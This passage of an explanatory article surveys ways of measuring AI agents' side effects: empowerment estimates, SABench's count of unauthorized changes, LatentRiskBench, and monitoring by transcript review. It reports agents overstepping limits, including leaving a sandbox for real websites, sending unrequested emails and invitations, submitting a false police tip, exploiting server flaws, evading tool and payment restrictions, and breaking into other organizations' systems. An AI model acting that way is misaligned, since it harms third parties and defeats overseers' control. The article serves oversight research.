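Subtracting the second score from the first cancels P(o*) and leaves log P(o* | o, a) / P(o* | o), which measures how much the action changed the probability of the later observation. Suppose an account page makes up 5 per cent of all later observations, 15 per cent of those that follow a login page, and 60 per cent of those that follow a login page and a correct password. The first score is log₂ (60/5) = log₂ 12, the second is log₂ (15/5) = log₂ 3, and the difference is 2 bits. Averaging the differences over the transcripts gives the estimate. With limited data, the two scores can contain errors that don't cancel.

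Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on text versions of two puzzles where they could calculate the correct values directly: a five-by-five grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between three rods. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculations was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means that both put every case in the same order. When the researchers randomly reworded the observations, EELMA's typical error in the grid was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that counts each distinct sentence as a separate state.

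The researchers proposed effective empowerment as a measure of general ability, reasoning that an agent with more influence over its future can reach more goals. They compared it with task rewards on WebArena, a set of practice websites. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three kinds of site, but there was no clear relationship on the fourth, a shop. The researchers suspect that reasoning about prices was the harder part there. These comparisons involved only four models, and the correlation fell to 0.39 when all the sites were pooled. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, effective empowerment ranked three models correctly for airline tasks but in reverse order for retail ones. The weaker models had invented invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages, and EELMA counted that variety as influence.

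In the test most relevant to oversight, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage a shop. GPT-4o, given a short memory, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and invalid ones −0.09. (The true value can't be negative, so part of this is estimation error.) Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such jumps to detect an agent taking control of a system, without anyone listing the dangerous actions beforehand. The idea is reasonable, but the comparison started with actions already known to be login attempts, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise when scanning everything an agent does.

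### What a single number leaves out

In WebArena tasks that used a copy of Reddit, the open-weight model Qwen had about as much effective empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3, although it did badly at the tasks. In 40 per cent of its runs, it had gone to real websites outside the test environment. An overseer would want to know this but couldn't have learned it from the empowerment score, which was similar to that of a model with ordinary influence over the copy of Reddit.

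Effective empowerment can also fall as an agent does more harm, because it depends on how much the agent varies its behaviour. Suppose the household robot visits the tap 100 times, and each time either opens it or does nothing. The handle's position later shows which it did. Someone closes the tap and dries the cellar between visits.

| Chance that the robot opens the tap | Effective empowerment at the tap (bits) | Floods expected in 100 visits |
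|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 90 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 99 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 |

A robot that always opens the tap scores zero, because learning what it did adds nothing to what we could already predict. The standard definition avoids this by taking the maximum, which is 1 bit in every row, but it then gives the same score to a robot that floods the cellar daily and one that never does. Neither version's numbers would change if the robot were switching a lamp instead.

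Calculating the mutual information for each feature separately, as Seitzer and colleagues do for objects, would show which features the agent influences. But that requires a list of features, which the single number was supposed to make unnecessary. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions, so an email that persuades somebody to do something foolish might barely count.

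### Comparing changes with permissions

Developers who want to know about the side effects of tool-using agents currently have more direct tests. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies the starting state, the result the user wants, and the changes that the user has authorized. A program extracts every successful change from the agent's record, replays the changes on the starting state to see whether the agent reached the goal, and calculates

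collateral damage = changes made − changes authorized,

where the minus sign removes the authorized changes from the list and a few bookkeeping changes count as authorized. No language model judges the outcome.

Each of eleven models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs in all. They reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2 per cent. The table shows the four kinds of trap.

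| Trap | Example request | Unauthorized change | Runs with collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's email about a plan, when two emails match | Forwarding one without asking which | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
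| Cascade | Move a meeting to 11 a.m. | Sending unrequested invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

Among runs that reached the goal, 12.8 per cent caused collateral damage. This figure overstates how careless successful agents were, because the ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as a success. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek V3.2 caused collateral damage in 23.9 per cent of runs, compared with 7.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so these rates may already be out of date.

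SABench measures whether the agent had permission, not how much harm it did, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts the same as a confidential email to the wrong person. People also don't always agree about permission. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, but not on the rest. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of those 78. Counting only changes visible outside the workplace halves the overall rate to 7.6 per cent.

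### Harmless actions in the wrong state

Closing the front door is harmless for the household robot to do unless the owner is outside without a key. For *LatentRiskBench*, Cong, He and colleagues (2026) wrote workplace versions of this problem as 100 pairs of records. Both records in a pair end in the same action, but the action breaks company policy in only one of them. For example, sending a draft advertisement to an outside marketing platform breaks policy if the agent earlier copied internal prices into the draft.

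A language model that saw only the final action detected 9 per cent of the violations. When it first reconstructed the state from the earlier steps, it detected 96 per cent and passed 94 per cent of the harmless twins. The state here is a fixed set of variables, including what the draft contains, where it is going, who has approved it and how sensitive the data are. A set of rules that used the earlier steps without reconstructing the state left 92 per cent of the violations in place, so access to those steps was not enough.

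The gap between 9 and 96 per cent is partly due to how Cong and colleagues chose their cases. They kept only violations that the reconstructed state revealed and no individual action did. Their four-week audit of a marketing agent already in use at a company gives a better indication of how much this matters in practice. Only 8 per cent of the agent's workflows ended in a violation, but the researchers' measure of unresolved risk, which includes proposed actions that had not yet caused harm, was 61 per cent.

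### Variables that people chose

SABench and LatentRiskBench avoid most of the problems with learned features because people chose the variables. Each variable has a name, so a reviewer can see, for example, which calendar event changed. Designers can also easily include rare events, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings, by writing a task about them instead of waiting for an agent to cause them by accident.

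In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) automated part of this work. They ran 128 software functions from a popular test of tool use in a simulator and compared the state before and after each one. They found that 49 of the functions change something, and recorded what each one changes. None of the functions' descriptions had mentioned that a call deletes, sends or pays. They had to exclude a clock and some random-number generators from the comparison because these change by themselves, like the television in the robot's room. They counted a change as destructive if at least one of four judges, two people and two language models, marked it as such, which gave 24 destructive changes. If the software changed, rerunning the functions could update the list of changes.

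Such tests miss anything outside the chosen state. SABench records that an email left the company, but not what its recipient did next. If a policy depends on something that Cong and colleagues' variables don't include, reconstructing those variables won't reveal a violation. If whoever wrote the household robot's list by hand had never seen the plumbing, the list might include the box, the lamp and the tap but not the cellar. Learned features may help here, because an encoder can pick up a variable that nobody listed if the observations contain some trace of it. The overseer would then have an unnamed number that changes when the robot turns the tap, and would still have to find out what it represents.

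### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model submitted a form on 18 July indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

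In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour. Models had submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases had little impact on the world. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, says that the company found the problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July, and takes this as a sign that it knew too little about what the models were doing at the time.

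The model submitted the form directly and immediately, and its transcript presumably recorded this, since a review later found it. It then took a long time for someone to recognize that the action was important and tell the police. The later consequences were harder to see, because a spam filter and the people behind it determined whether an investigator spent time on the tip, and the result was in police records that the model couldn't observe. This influence was therefore indirect and unobserved, like the flood, and no record of the model's screen could have shown how much harm it did.

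The incident provides no evidence that learned features would have caught it. If a practice form and a police form both led to a page thanking the visitor, an encoder trained to predict actions could represent the two submissions similarly. A permission check like SABench's would have needed a rule about real websites, since the model's task was to carry out examples on whatever page it was given.

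Searching transcripts afterwards can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

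In all four cases, the evaluation's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A list based on the evaluation's design of what the model could affect would have left out every system it broke into.
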